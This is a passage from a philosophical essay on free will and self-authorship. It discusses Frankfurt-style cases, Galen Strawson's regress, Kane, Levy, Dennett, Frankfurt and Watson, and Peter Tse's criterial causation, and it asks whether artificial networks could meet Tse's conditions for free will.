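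Derk Pereboom answered with a case in which the sign does not settle the decision. Joe is considering whether to claim a tax deduction he knows is illegal. He could decide against it only for moral reasons, and only after giving them a certain amount of attention. He is able to give them that much attention, but doing so would not guarantee an honest decision. A neuroscientist has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that will make him cheat if his attention reaches that level. It never does, and Joe decides to cheat without interference. Nothing before the decision guaranteed it, so the first half of the dilemma does not apply. Joe still could not have decided to be honest, because the device would have acted first.

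Joe's one alternative was to think harder about morality. Pereboom replies that having this alternative could not be what makes Joe blameworthy, because thinking harder would not by itself have been honest, and Joe had no idea that it would set off a device. Pereboom's case seems to escape the dilemma as Kane and Widerker stated it, but some libertarians still insist that Joe is to blame for failing to think harder, and only indirectly for cheating.

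List resists Frankfurt in a different way. He separates the agent's state from that of the agent's surroundings. Black is part of Jones's surroundings, so List can say that Jones had the inner capacity to decide otherwise but faced an external obstacle. On this view, Jones differs from the obsessive traveller, whose obstacle was internal.

If Frankfurt is right, his case removes one reason for thinking that determinism threatens responsibility, but another remains. Pereboom agrees that responsibility doesn't require alternatives, yet he is still a sceptic about responsibility because he thinks people are not the sources of their acts in the way that desert would require.

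### Whether self-revision adds options

A trainee taxi driver cannot drive from Charing Cross to an obscure street from memory, but can three years later. In the everyday sense, learning has given the driver a new option, but the accounts above treat the change differently.

If the consequence argument is sound, learning the route does not give the trainee a choice about driving it. The studying followed from the past and the laws of nature, just as the later driving did, so the trainee had no choice about either.

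The conditional analysis counts the trainee's new option, because they would have failed if they had tried to drive the route in the first week, and would succeed if they tried after qualifying. But it does not account for another valuable kind of self-revision. Suppose the obsessive traveller has therapy and can at last bring themselves to book a different train. According to the conditional analysis, they could have booked it all along, so the therapy gave them no new option.

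For McCarthy, the answer again depends on where we disconnect the outputs. If we free the nerve signals to the muscles, the trainee could have driven the route in the first week, since some series of signals would have steered the taxi there. If we free only the decisions, the trainee could not have, because the rest of the brain lacked the knowledge. McCarthy also wants robots to be able to notice when they have too few options and arrange to have more. His human example is learning mathematics to have a wider choice of scientific careers. He counts one situation as at least as free as another if every result achievable by a single action in the second is also achievable by a single action in the first.

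Self-revision can remove choices too. A practised driver may turn left at a familiar junction without comparing the alternatives, so by McCarthy's standard that turn no longer involves free will. The driver can reach more destinations but makes fewer decisions on the way. People also limit their later options on purpose, for example by promising to love someone until death.

In List's terms, what the trainee knows is part of their psychological state. No history leads directly from their state in the first week to driving the route from memory, but some lead there through years of study. Learning therefore moves the trainee to a state with a new branch. This is the clearest sense in which self-revision could add alternatives to a determined system. The new branch faces the same objection as the old ones, though, because the physical state at each moment still has only one continuation.

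On Frankfurt's view, Jones's responsibility doesn't depend on how many options he has, so gaining more through learning wouldn't affect it. Learning might still matter by changing the reasons he acts on. If Jones had spent years learning to control his temper, and Black had interfered with neither the learning nor his later restraint, that restraint would be Jones's own, even if Black would have stopped him from losing his temper.

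## Can a system be the author of what it has become?

Suppose a father often shouts at his children. He decides to change, practises leaving the room when he feels angry, and after two years he rarely shouts. He would probably take some credit for his new patience, because he worked for it. But the man who decided to change was the product of his genes, his parents and much else he had not chosen.

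In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that people are partly responsible for their characters because their own acts formed them. He rejects the excuse that someone is just a careless sort of person, because people become careless by living carelessly, as they become unjust by cheating and self-indulgent by drinking. Athletes likewise train by repeating the activity they want to be good at. Aristotle thinks only a thoroughly senseless person could fail to know that repeated acts form character, so someone who keeps cheating becomes unjust voluntarily.

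It doesn't follow that he can stop when he likes. A man who ruins his health by ignoring his doctors cannot get well just by wishing to, and nobody can call back a stone they have thrown, though they could have held on to it. In *Choice and Moral Responsibility in Nicomachean Ethics iii 1-5*, Bobzien reads the passage as explaining how people can be responsible for the consequences of their actions, including their character.

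Aristotle also considers the objection that perhaps nobody is to blame for pursuing the wrong things, because everyone pursues what seems good to them, and what seems good depends on their character. He answers that good people would then deserve no credit either, since their better judgement would be a gift of birth. This makes the objection harder to accept, but someone could accept it and give up praise along with blame. Aristotle himself concludes only that we are "somehow partly responsible" for our states of character.

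His account of choice makes even this hard to secure. He says that children act voluntarily but do not choose, because choice requires deliberation. So a child's acts begin to form a character before the child can deliberate about what sort of person to become. By the time the father could think about his temper, he already had both the temper and whatever made him want to be rid of it.

### Strawson's regress

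The British philosopher Galen Strawson argues that no amount of self-improvement can make people ultimately responsible for what they do. His argument in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) runs roughly as follows:

1. When people act for a reason, what they do depends on what they are like mentally, including their values and preferences.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for an act, they must be ultimately responsible for being like that, at least in the respects that matter.
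3. For this, they must have consciously chosen to be like that, and succeeded in bringing it about.
4. But nobody can make such a choice without already having some values or preferences to base it on.
5. So they must be ultimately responsible for those earlier values too, which means that they chose them on the basis of still earlier ones, and so on.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything they do.

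The argument doesn't depend on determinism. If the father's wish to change came from a chance event in his brain instead of from his upbringing, he did not choose that event either.

Strawson accepts that people can change themselves. He calls their deliberate attempts to do so "S-procedures", and the father's habit of leaving the room is one. On Strawson's view, the father tried to change when many others don't, and kept going for two years, because he already had certain features, such as persistence. Some of these may have come from earlier S-procedures, but there must have been a first S-procedure, and he undertook it because of heredity, early experience or chance.

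Strawson uses the story of heaven and hell to explain ultimate responsibility, the kind of responsibility that would make it at least intelligible to call eternal torment a just punishment. People can believe they have it without being religious. For example, someone on the way to buy a cake with their last ten-pound note passes a person collecting for Oxfam and feels that what they do next is completely up to them. Strawson thinks this feeling survives even in people who accept his argument.

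Step 2 is the easiest to dispute. Strawson reports that in fifteen years only two of his students had rejected the argument, but those students had learned it from him. In experiments by Nahmias and colleagues, most participants held agents responsible even though earlier events had completely caused the agents' mental states. Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense both supports and contradicts the demand that people create themselves. If so, an appeal to common sense can't establish step 2.

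### The same regress in a network

The regress is easy to follow in an artificial network, because every stage is a number. The single unit described earlier learned to turn an input of 2 into an output of 3, and its weight went from 0.5 to 0.9, 1.14, 1.284 and then about 1.37. With that input, target and learning rate, gradient descent reduces to one line:

new weight = 0.6 × old weight + 0.6

So 1.37 came from 1.284, which came from 1.14, and so on back to the starting value of 0.5, which the unit did not set. A program usually generates a large network's starting weights at random before training begins.

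The starting weight matters less with each update. A second unit that started at −2 would go to −0.6, then 0.24, then 0.744, and after 20 rounds both weights would be within 0.0002 of 1.5. A system's starting point can therefore have almost no effect on what it eventually becomes. This doesn't make the system the author of what it has become, because the input and target determine the final weight, and the unit did not pick those either. A person whose values come mostly from the army rather than their childhood is in a similar position.

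Ordinary training doesn't reach step 4, since the network never chooses to become anything. Fan and colleagues' model, which edited a copy of its own weights and could withdraw the edit, came closer to an S-procedure. But its original weights produced both the edit and the decision about whether to keep it, by a standard researchers had set. The father has deliberately revised himself many more times than the model has, but he also began with something he did not choose. So if the regress shows that the model is not ultimately responsible for what it became, the same is true of him.

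### Kane's self-forming actions

The libertarian Robert Kane agrees that responsibility for acts requires some responsibility for oneself, but he thinks the regress can stop. In *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood*, Kane (2009) imagines a young man on trial for a robbery in which he beat his victim to death. As observers in court hear about the neglect and abuse he suffered as a child, they begin to blame the people who raised him as well, but they still wonder whether he is partly responsible. Kane thinks this depends on whether the young man's upbringing and other influences completely determined what he became.

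Kane defines ultimate responsibility as responsibility for anything that was a sufficient reason, cause or motive for the act. If an act had no sufficient cause or motive, the person doesn't have to be responsible for anything further back, so the regress ends there. Kane calls such acts self-forming actions. Most free acts don't have to be self-forming. A person can act from a settled character, unable at that moment to do anything else, and still be ultimately responsible if self-forming actions helped to produce that character.

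Kane's main example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She believes she should stop and call for help, but she also wants to go on for the sake of her career. Kane supposes that two connected networks of nerve cells represent these motives, each interfering with the other, and that she chooses when one of them reaches a certain level of activity. The conflict makes her brain sensitive to tiny undetermined events, so nothing determines in advance which network will reach that level first.

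Kane argues that the businesswoman is responsible whichever option she chooses. Someone who solves a mathematical problem despite random noise in their brain has still solved it, even though they might have failed. The businesswoman is making two efforts of this kind at once, and the obstacle to each is her own desire to do the other thing. Whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts. People do not notice themselves making two efforts at once, but Kane points out that they do not notice the brain's parallel processing in vision either.

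On this view, the father is partly the author of his patience if he was torn about whether to change and nothing determined how he would decide. If earlier events determined that decision and every one before it, two years of practice could not make him ultimately responsible for his patience. For the same reason, a network with a fixed training rule and a seeded random-number generator could not be ultimately responsible for what it becomes, however often it revises itself.

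There is little evidence that brains work as Kane's theory requires. The theory suggests that there should be more noise when people face an important choice and feel torn, but Maoz and colleagues' experiment with charities suggested the opposite. However, the experiment measured only one kind of brain signal, and it could not show whether any fluctuations in that signal were truly undetermined.

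### The objection from luck

Suppose there was a 60% chance that the businesswoman would stop to help. Imagine 100 exact copies of her, each in an exact copy of the alley. About 60 would help and about 40 would go to the meeting. Until the moment of choice, all of them would have the same conscience and ambition and be making the same two efforts. It is hard to see why the 60 should deserve praise and the 40 blame.

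Levy argues in *Hard Luck* that this sort of luck defeats the usual libertarian theories. In a review of the book, Bailey highlights a principle from its footnotes that a person is responsible for doing one thing only if they are responsible for doing it *rather than* another. By this principle, the businesswoman is not responsible for helping if luck is an essential part of why she helped rather than walked on.

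Kane replies that the word "luck" implies a lack of control, whereas "undetermined" does not. He describes an assassin whose arm might jerk because of undetermined events in his nerves. If the assassin hits the prime minister, he was lucky in that he might have missed, but he is clearly responsible for the killing. This shows that a person can be responsible for an undetermined outcome. But the assassin had only one aim, which explains what he did, whereas the businesswoman had two, which would explain the opposite choice equally well.

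Other philosophers disagree about whether reasons can fill this gap. In *Bad luck once again*, Levy objects that such theories cannot use the agent's reasons to explain a choice in the way they need to. McCall and Lowe answer that a reason can explain why someone did one thing rather than another without making it inevitable, and that Levy assumes the opposite without argument. In everyday terms they are right, because "she couldn't leave the victim there" explains why the businesswoman stopped, but it doesn't explain how she differed from the 40 copies who felt the same concern and walked on. Bailey asks why responsibility should require an explanation of that difference, and finds that Levy gives little argument that it does.

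Kane has a good case that an undetermined choice can be intentional and can belong to the person who makes it, but he has not shown that she controls it better than she would if her reasons had determined it. He concedes that indeterminism reduces her control over each of the two things she is trying to do, though he thinks free will requires this resistance. Strawson raises a further difficulty. The businesswoman's character shaped her efforts, and unless she had already formed that character herself, the strength of her conscience and ambition came from elsewhere. Kane claims only that people are responsible for themselves to some degree, but Strawson doubts that adding chance makes them responsible even to that degree. Peter Tse thinks a brain can avoid both the regress and the problem of luck by resetting the conditions under which its cells will respond.

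### Growing into responsibility

Daniel Dennett, an American compatibilist, thought that arguments tracing choices back to the distant past contain the same mistake as a certain proof that there are no mammals. The proof assumes that every mammal has a mammal for a mother and that there have been only finitely many mammals. A single mammal would then require an endless line of mothers before it, which contradicts the second assumption, so there have never been any mammals. The mistake is to assume a sharp boundary between mammals and their ancestors. Reptiles gave rise to mammals through a long series of intermediate animals, none of which was clearly the first mammal.

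In *Dennett on the Consequence Argument Against Compatibilism*, Vallicella quotes Dennett's conclusion that my present choice is up to me because recent choices that led to it were up to me, and so on, "not to infinity, but far enough back" for there to be a self that my decisions can be up to.

Children do seem to become responsible in this gradual way. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Peter Strawson, Galen's father, describes how parents treat a young child partly as someone to manage and partly as someone who can answer for what they do, and how the balance shifts towards the second as the child grows. He thought it would be grotesque to say that the child's behaviour gradually stops being determined as this happens.

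But the comparison with mammals has two weaknesses. Vallicella observes that we can tell the argument about mammals has gone wrong because we know that mammals exist. We don't know in the same way that anyone is ultimately responsible, since that is what the dispute is about. The comparison also requires responsibility to increase from one stage to the next. An animal can be slightly more like a mammal than its mother was, but Galen Strawson's step 2 implies that an act cannot carry ultimate responsibility that the self behind it lacked. So if a newborn has none, it cannot gain any through a series of small steps.

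So gradual growth doesn't answer the regress. Appealing to it means rejecting the demand for ultimate responsibility in favour of another kind, which depends on abilities such as foreseeing consequences, restraining an impulse and learning from criticism. These abilities clearly develop in creatures that once lacked them, and people can use the ones they have to acquire more. The father could foresee what his shouting would do to his children before he could control it, and he used that foresight to gain control. This is a real achievement of self-revision, however he came by his foresight. A network could in principle develop in the same way, and starting from random weights wouldn't make its self-revision any less real.

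In *The luck problem for compatibilists*, Levy argues that compatibilists cannot make up for a person's luck in their origins by pointing to what the person did later. Bailey describes Levy's dilemma, the "luck pincer". The father may have decided to change because he is conscientious by nature, which is luck in his constitution, or because a radio programme about anger happened to catch him in a receptive mood, which is luck at the time of the decision. Levy holds that either kind removes responsibility. Hill, in *What's Luck Got to Do with the Luck Pincer?*, rejects both halves of the argument, saying that some morally significant events involve neither kind of luck and that the two kinds do not each rule out responsibility. Hill's side seems stronger when it comes to abilities, because the father can control his temper now even if he was lucky to learn how.

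### Wanting the will one has

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, locates freedom in the structure of a person's desires and says very little about their history. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not have another desire. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to crave their drug, in order to understand them, without wanting to take it. When a person wants a particular desire to move them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

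Frankfurt thinks second-order volitions are essential to being a person. An agent without them is a "wanton", which acts on whichever desire is strongest and does not care which one that is. A wanton may be clever and reason carefully about how to get what it wants. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons.

He describes three drug addicts, none of whom can resist the drug:

- The unwilling addict hates the addiction and wants the desire to abstain to win. When it loses, he takes the drug against his will.
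- The wanton addict never considers which desire he wants to act on.
- The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it faded.

Frankfurt says that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will and may be responsible for taking it. But the addict's will is not free, because he would take the drug even if he wanted his will to be different. Having a free will means being free to have the will one wants, and Frankfurt sees no reason why earlier causes could not determine that someone has this freedom. He also doesn't think it matters whether the person created their own desires, so his account avoids the regress.

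On this view, the task of self-revision is to bring the desires that move a person into line with the ones they want to be moved by. Before the father changed, he was like the unwilling addict whenever he shouted. The obsessive traveller who wanted to be rid of the obsession, and lost it through therapy, gained the same kind of freedom as the father. But people can also resolve the conflict by changing which desires they want to be moved by. If the father had decided that he liked being feared, he would have gone on shouting, now of his own free will.

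The account also has to explain why a second-order desire represents the person any better than a first-order one. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, points out that a second-order desire is only another desire. If someone can be indifferent to which first-order desire wins, they can also be indifferent to which second-order desire wins. Suppose an engineer gives the train-booking agent one score for low fares, another for punctuality, and a setting that determines which score prevails. That role doesn't make the setting the agent's own preference.

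Frankfurt saw that the orders of desire could go on for ever. He argued that when a person commits themselves decisively to one desire, there is no further question about whether they want to want it. Watson called this arbitrary, because it ends the series without saying what connects the commitment to the person. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, reports that Frankfurt later conceded that decisive commitment was a "terribly obscure" idea. Peeters thinks that Frankfurt's attempts to repair the account stop the series but do not give a sufficient basis for personhood.

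Watson himself proposes that a desire's source matters more than its order. People act freely when their values govern what they do. These values are roughly the aims and principles they would defend in a calm and honest moment. The father can defend his wish to be patient but not his urge to shout, and this is a better reason to identify him with the wish than its being a desire about a desire. He could question any one of his values, but only by relying on others. Watson distinguishes values from attitudes that people merely retain from their upbringing, such as an aversion to divorce in someone who sees no reason to stay married.

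But upbringing influences what people are willing to defend as well as what they feel, so the father's values also have a history he did not choose. Watson and Frankfurt describe what makes a desire someone's own now, whatever produced it. They can say that the father acts from his own values when he keeps his temper, but not that he is the ultimate source of those values.

### If the regress succeeds

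Even if Strawson is right, the father has changed, and he changed because he meant to. Strawson accepts that people can have the responsibility that compatibilists describe, which does not require them to be responsible for their own nature. He also says that many practices of punishment and reward seem practically indispensable. But he denies that any punishment or reward is ultimately just. This puts him close to Pereboom, who rejects basic desert.

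Free choice in List's sense is also still possible, because it does not require the agent to be the ultimate source of its own character. A person or a network could therefore meet List's conditions without being ultimately responsible for anything.

Strawson writes that punishing people for their actions is exactly as just as punishing them for the natural colour of their hair. As a claim about ultimate desert, this follows from his argument. But the comparison ignores whether persuasion can change the trait. Aristotle noticed that nobody tries to persuade another person not to feel hot or hungry, because they would feel it just the same. A complaint from one of his children, however, could give the father a reason to work on his temper.

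## Can a brain be free because it resets its own connections?

If a child's complaint leads her father to hold his temper the next time, his brain has changed in between. Peter Tse, a cognitive neuroscientist at Dartmouth College, thinks people have free will because their brains can make such changes. He presented the theory in *The neural basis of free will* (2013) and extended it in a later chapter, *Two Types of Libertarian Free Will are Realized in the Human Brain*. Tse believes free choice requires determinism to be false, but he does not believe in a soul or anything else beyond the physical brain.

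### Changing what a cell responds to

Neuroscientists often describe one nerve cell as driving the next, as one falling domino knocks over another. Tse thinks this is incomplete, because whether a cell fires (sends a pulse) depends on the strengths of its synapses as well as on the pulses that reach it. He calls the requirements for firing the cell's criteria. Bishop, in *Neural Basis of Free Will*, a review of the 2013 book, quotes his definition of criteria as "conditions on input that can be met in multiple ways and to differing degrees". Criterial causation is Tse's name for causing later events by resetting these conditions. According to Bishop, it has three stages:

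1. **Present activity sets the conditions.** Pulses from other cells change the strengths of a cell's synapses, and so change what will make it fire.
2. **Variable input arrives.** Later pulses reach the cell in combinations and at times that depend partly on chance.
3. **The conditions are met or not.** The cell fires if its voltage reaches the threshold, and otherwise it does not.

Tse allows chance a part in the setting of the conditions and in the input, but not in the last stage.

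Suppose, for example, that a cell fires when pulses with a combined strength of at least 1 arrive together. It has three inputs, A, B and C, with strengths of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. A and B together make it fire (1.2), but A and C do not (0.8). If other cells then change the strengths to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6, A and C will make it fire, but A and B will not. If they change all three to 0.5, any of the three pairs can meet the condition for firing, and tiny variations in timing may determine which pair arrives first.

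*A strange conception of free will* (2013), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes a magazine essay in which Tse explains that this resetting happens within milliseconds and is temporary. He compares it to changing the combination on a padlock without opening it. The effect may not appear until the right input arrives, so resetting can be a cause long before anything visible happens. Levy, writing for The Conversation, finds the neuroscience intriguing but far from settled.

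Researchers also disagree about whether criteria are causes. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* describes an animal that learns to approach when it hears a tone, because the tone signals a reward. If the tone later signals punishment, the same pulses from the hearing areas of the brain lead the animal to stay away. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell concludes that explanations of behaviour must include the connections that give a signal its effect. The philosopher Aliya Rumana agrees that the distinction is useful, but thinks criteria explain what a brain can do and that calling them causes can mislead. The argument about free will can proceed either way, since both accept that changing the connections changes the later response.

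### Shaping the next response

Tse concedes that nothing can cause itself, so a thought cannot change the brain activity that underlies it at that moment. But it can lead to changes in synapses that affect which thoughts and actions follow later input. The father can prepare his brain to respond differently to the next provocation, even though he cannot undo the anger he is feeling now.

In the magazine essay, Tse gives the example of a host planning a dinner party. The host imagines serving steak, remembers that one guest is a vegetarian, and sets the criteria "delicious; not meat" for whatever comes to mind next. Spinach lasagne comes to mind first. Another dish might have come to mind instead, but only one without meat. Tse locates free will mainly in this kind of deliberation, which depends on voluntary attention, and not in the simple movements that Libet studied. Dartmouth's *Neuroscientist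 Says Humans Are Wired for Free Will* traces the idea to the American philosopher and psychologist William James, who thought that the mind generates possibilities partly at random and then selects among them.

Tse offers the theory as an answer to Galen Strawson's regress argument, which Tse thinks depends on self-causation being impossible. Levy (2013), reviewing *The Neural Basis of Free Will*, objects that Strawson already assumes people change how they respond. Strawson asks where those changes come from, and describing the cells involved does not answer that question. Levy is right, because the host ruled out meat from concern for a guest, and resetting synapses does not make the host the original source of that concern.

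### Four conditions and a fifth

Tse gives four conditions for what he calls strong free will:

1. A being's information-processing circuits must have several courses of physical or mental activity open to them.
2. It must really be able to choose among them.
3. Once it has chosen, it must have been able to choose otherwise.
4. The choice must depend on the information held in those circuits, and not on randomness alone.

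Tse thinks that a tiger meets all four. If it needs an escape route, several may be good enough, and chance can settle which of these it takes. He calls this type 1 free will. But no tiger thinks that next year it would like to be a different kind of tiger. Type 2 free will, which Tse also calls metafree will, has a further condition:

5. Present choices must lead, perhaps after long practice, to changes in the nervous system by which the being can make itself "a new kind of chooser".

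Within about a year, a person who decides to learn Chinese can have a brain that understands and produces the language. Rapid resetting would fade too soon to produce this change. Tse attributes the change to long-term potentiation, which can last much longer. The person can then make choices they didn't have before, such as whether to answer a letter in Chinese.

Tse holds that only humans have type 2 free will, and that animals are therefore amoral while people bear some responsibility for their characters. The chapter gives no evidence about what tigers can want, but the distinction does not depend on whether tigers have type 2 free will. Tse's *Free Imagination* (2024) connects the distinction with second-order desires, which are also central to Frankfurt's account. But Tse also asks whether people can get the will they want by working on themselves, and whether the outcome could have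 been different.

His fullest example is a New Year's resolution. In late December, someone disgusted by their lack of integrity decides to develop more of it. They first think of being more punctual, but reject the idea because it would not improve their integrity enough. Then they think of keeping their word better, and accept it. After several months of practice, they may acquire the character they wanted. Chance affected the order in which the ideas arose, so they might instead have resolved to be more honest. But whatever they resolved had to improve their integrity, because that was the criterion they had set.

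### The reply to the luck objection

In 2013 Levy complained that Tse had ignored the luck objection. In the later chapter, Tse agrees that the objection damages Kane's theory, because nothing the businesswoman has settled in advance governs whether her conscience or her ambition prevails. In the December example, the person's own criterion governs the result. Tse concludes that the person is responsible for having made a resolution that improves their integrity, but not fully responsible for having made this one instead of another. He also accepts that people are not responsible for the character they began with, so he claims only that they are partly responsible.

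This is a good reply when the acceptable options are about equally good. Nobody would blame the host for serving lasagne instead of risotto, so it doesn't matter if chance picked the dish. The reply is harder to defend when the options differ morally. In The Conversation, Levy imagines someone who will either give money to charity or spend it selfishly, and whose criteria exclude only burning it or eating it. Chance then settles whether the person gives the money or spends it selfishly, which is what we would praise or blame them for.

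Tse could reply that a decent person's criteria would also exclude the selfish option. But then the criteria ensure that the money goes to charity, and chance affects only which charity gets it. A determined brain could have the same criteria, so the better this reply works, the less the person's responsibility depends on chance.

Setting the criteria raises the same problem. Tse writes that we set the ones we do because of the kind of agent we are. If a person's character determined the criteria, Strawson will ask where that character came from, and if chance determined them, the luck objection applies again. Tse adds that people keep comparing themselves with the person they want to be and adjusting, so that character develops in small steps over years. This is real self-control, and it resembles Dennett's account of how responsibility grows, but it does not give people the ultimate responsibility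 that Kane wanted.

### Why Tse needs real chance

Tse's account requires the world itself to be indeterministic, and an unpredictable brain would not be enough. One reason is his third condition, "could have chosen otherwise", which he interprets to mean that a different choice could have followed from exactly the same past. If someone asks you to name a woman politician with red hair, you might say Angela Merkel. Tse holds that if the universe could return to the moment of the question, you might say Margaret Thatcher instead. He accepts that people in a deterministic world could act without coercion, but he calls this a weak kind of free will.

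His other reason is an argument by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, known as the exclusion argument. Suppose a toothache sends someone to the dentist. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The person's physical state at any moment fixes their mental state at that moment, including the pain.
2. Every physical event, such as the walk to the dentist, has an earlier physical cause that is sufficient to produce it.
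3. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing else happening at the same time is also its cause.
4. So the pain does not cause the walk by hurting. The physical events in the brain do all the work.

If this is right, intentions have no effect on what people do, and free will of any useful kind disappears. Tse rejects step 2. If some events are truly undetermined, an earlier physical state fixes a range of possible outcomes and their probabilities, but it is not sufficient for the outcome that occurs. He thinks this allows information to affect what happens. Particles in the brain could take many paths, and only some of these would produce a pattern of pulses that meets a cell's criteria. The criteria therefore filter what can happen next. In a deterministic world, only one path would be possible, so the criteria would have nothing to filter.

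The theory also requires small undetermined events to affect the timing of pulses. Tse points to the single magnesium atoms that block NMDA receptors, and argues that the brain amplifies randomness at this scale. He notes that a single photon can trigger firing in the retina. This is a striking example of amplification, but it does not show that people's decisions depend on such events. In *A strange conception of free will*, the biologist Jerry Coyne objects that nobody knows whether quantum effects alter the firing of nerve cells, much less behaviour. Tse also argues that evolution favoured animals with libertarian free will. However, an animal whose choices were determined but unpredictable would have been just as hard for a predator to catch.

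### Does chance make room for the mind?

Levy and Bishop both reply that Tse has misunderstood the principle behind step 2. Philosophers call it the causal closure of the physical, and Levy states it roughly as the claim that physical causes can account for physical events. That claim could be true whether or not physics is deterministic. If an atom decays by chance, no thought or intention need have contributed to the decay.

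Tse answered Levy on a philosophy blog and again in the chapter. He points out that Kim and others did define closure in terms of sufficient causes. Without the word "sufficient", step 3 does not apply, and Kim can no longer show that a mental cause would be superfluous.

Tse is right about Kim's wording, but Kim's argument is easy to repair. Suppose that the complete physical state of a brain, including its synapses, gives a 70% chance that the person will walk to the dentist. If the pain raises the chance above 70%, the physical account was incomplete, which Tse does not want to say. If the chance stays at 70%, the pain has added nothing to the physical state's contribution. Tse could answer that the 70% already includes the relevant information because the synapses embody it, but synapses in a deterministic brain would embody it just as well.

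In the chapter, Tse quotes a better answer from the philosopher Eddy Nahmias. The host's brain cells could have embodied the criterion "not meat" in many different arrangements, and with any of them the host would still have planned a meal without meat. Without the criterion, the host might well have served steak. So the menu depended on the criterion rather than on the exact arrangement of cells. This is close to what List means by causal control. It gives thoughts a part in causing actions without requiring chance.

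If so, Tse needs indeterminism only for the claim that people could have chosen otherwise with the past unchanged. Anyone who accepts a compatibilist interpretation of "otherwise" can keep the rest of his theory, including type 2 free will.

Bishop would not accept this argument, because he thinks that if physics is causally complete, there is no free action of any kind. He thinks Tse concedes this by writing that there are "only particles interacting with particles". But Bishop's objection applies to every theory on which reasoning takes place in the physical brain, including List's. It also assumes that a physical explanation rules out an explanation in terms of intentions, and List's example of the two taxi drivers gives us reason to doubt that.

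In *A strange conception of free will*, Coyne accepts that nerve cells reset one another, but says that this is as deterministic as any other effect of one cell on another. He reads Tse as getting an open future only by adding quantum chance, which is no more under the person's control. Tse thinks criteria provide a middle way between determinism and randomness. He is partly right, because a process that tests random variations can be far from random as a whole, as evolution is. But the process still combines chance with whatever determines the test's result, so Tse has not found a third kind of cause. He does describe how the two could combine in a brain that uses chance for its own purposes.

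### Whether cells can decide

Bishop also objects to Tse's vocabulary. Tse writes that nerve cells "assess" their input and that groups of them "make decisions". People assess and decide, but in a cell the voltage either reaches a threshold or does not. If Sally buys a car for its fuel economy, that is her reason, and no cell in her brain has that reason or any other. Bishop thinks Tse switches between describing people and describing cells without noticing, and so appears to have explained a person's choice when he has described only a mechanism. He compares what Tse describes to a thermostat that could change its own setting.

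In The Transmitter, Tse contrasts thermostats with living things, though he does not present this as a reply to Bishop. A thermostat has no desires, and somebody else sets its target temperature. Human bodies and minds have innate goals shaped by natural selection, such as keeping hunger away, and correct their behaviour when they fall short of those goals. The difference in desires is important, but people did not set the target for their own hunger either, so an innate goal is not self-imposed just because it came from inside the body.

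Elsewhere Tse assigns control to executive circuits, large systems that plan, imagine and deliberate, and that can reset the synapses of other circuits. This partly meets the objection, since he does not think that a single cell is free. He can also drop the disputed words and say that the host decides to avoid meat, and that the brain retains the decision by changing synapses. But Bishop has still found a gap in the theory, because synapses also change when a person picks up an accent or hears an advertisement, and Tse needs to explain what makes some changes the person's own doing. His answer is voluntary attention, but a theory of free will is supposed to explain what "voluntary" means.

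### Could a digital network meet the five conditions?

Levy remarks that Tse's picture of the brain is not far from connectionism, an approach that models thinking with networks of simple artificial units. This raises the question of whether an artificial network could satisfy Tse's conditions, which his chapter does not consider. None of the five chapter titles in Tse's *A Neurophilosophy of Libertarian Free Will* (2024) mentions machines. Dartmouth's *On a Mission to Defend Free Will* reports his view that type 2 free will is uniquely human, but there he is contrasting humans with other animals. To reach a verdict on machines, we therefore have to apply his wording to cases he was not discussing. He might well object to this, since *The neural basis of free will* has a section called "The Neural Code Is Not Algorithmic".

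Language models have rough counterparts to both changes Tse describes. In-context learning resembles temporarily resetting synapses, and a lasting update to the weights is more like learning Chinese.

| Tse's condition | Pseudo-random draws | Physical random draws | Adding self-directed updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several courses open | Not once the program has its seed | Yes, if the source is truly undetermined | No difference |
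| Able to choose among them | It can compare options, but only one can follow | Yes, if comparing and picking count as choosing | No difference |
| Could have chosen otherwise | No | Yes, on the same assumption | No difference |
| Information, not chance alone, settles the choice | Yes | Yes | The network can change the information it uses |
| Can make itself a new kind of chooser | No, if the weights stay fixed | No, if the weights stay fixed | Partly, in the systems built so far |

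When the train-booking agent uses pseudo-random draws, its seed, state and input determine its output. The seed may itself have come from an undetermined physical event, such as electrical noise in the computer. In that case the agent might have booked a different train, but only if that earlier event had gone differently, because by the time of booking only one output was possible.

A physical source of undetermined numbers would remove this obstacle. The agent's scores would work like Tse's criteria, making the 9:10 more likely than the 10:40, and chance would settle which train it books. Tse says something similar about the tiger and its escape routes. If this is enough for the tiger, it seems enough for the agent too, unless something else about the tiger matters.

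As the first three conditions are worded, an engineer could make the agent able to choose just by replacing its number generator. It is hard to believe that the ability to choose depends on a component that does not make the agent any better at finding the right train. A defender of Tse could reply that real chance is necessary but not sufficient, and that the agent was missing something else. But then that missing feature, whatever it is, would be most of what distinguishes choosers from other systems.

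Tse suggests two such features. He thinks that free will worth having requires consciousness, because conscious deliberation sets the criteria. He also adds to the fourth condition that an agent must settle which criteria apply, though chance may settle which option wins. In the 2013 version, which Bishop quotes, the choice must be dictated "by us". The agent booking the train takes its criteria mostly from the traveller's request and its training, so it meets the condition as listed but probably not with this addition.

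Tse, like Kane, holds that self-directed updates cannot make up for determinism. Type 2 free will includes the first four conditions, and a system that gets its randomness from a seeded generator fails the third. If the random draws were physical, only the fifth condition would remain. Fan and colleagues' model partly met it, but the researchers decided what would count as an improvement. In Tse's December example, the person makes that decision, after finding their own lack of integrity disgusting. To match this, a network would have to find fault with its own way of choosing, by a standard it had adopted for itself, and then train itself to meet that standard.

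## Does learning make a mechanism the system's own?

The person in Tse's December example wants to become a different kind of chooser and trains for months to do it. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, requires much less for agency. He argues that agents must own the mechanism that produces their actions, meaning that it is theirs and not merely something somebody installed, and that they can come to own it only by learning. On this view, newborn babies are not yet agents but become agents by acting on the world and finding out what works.

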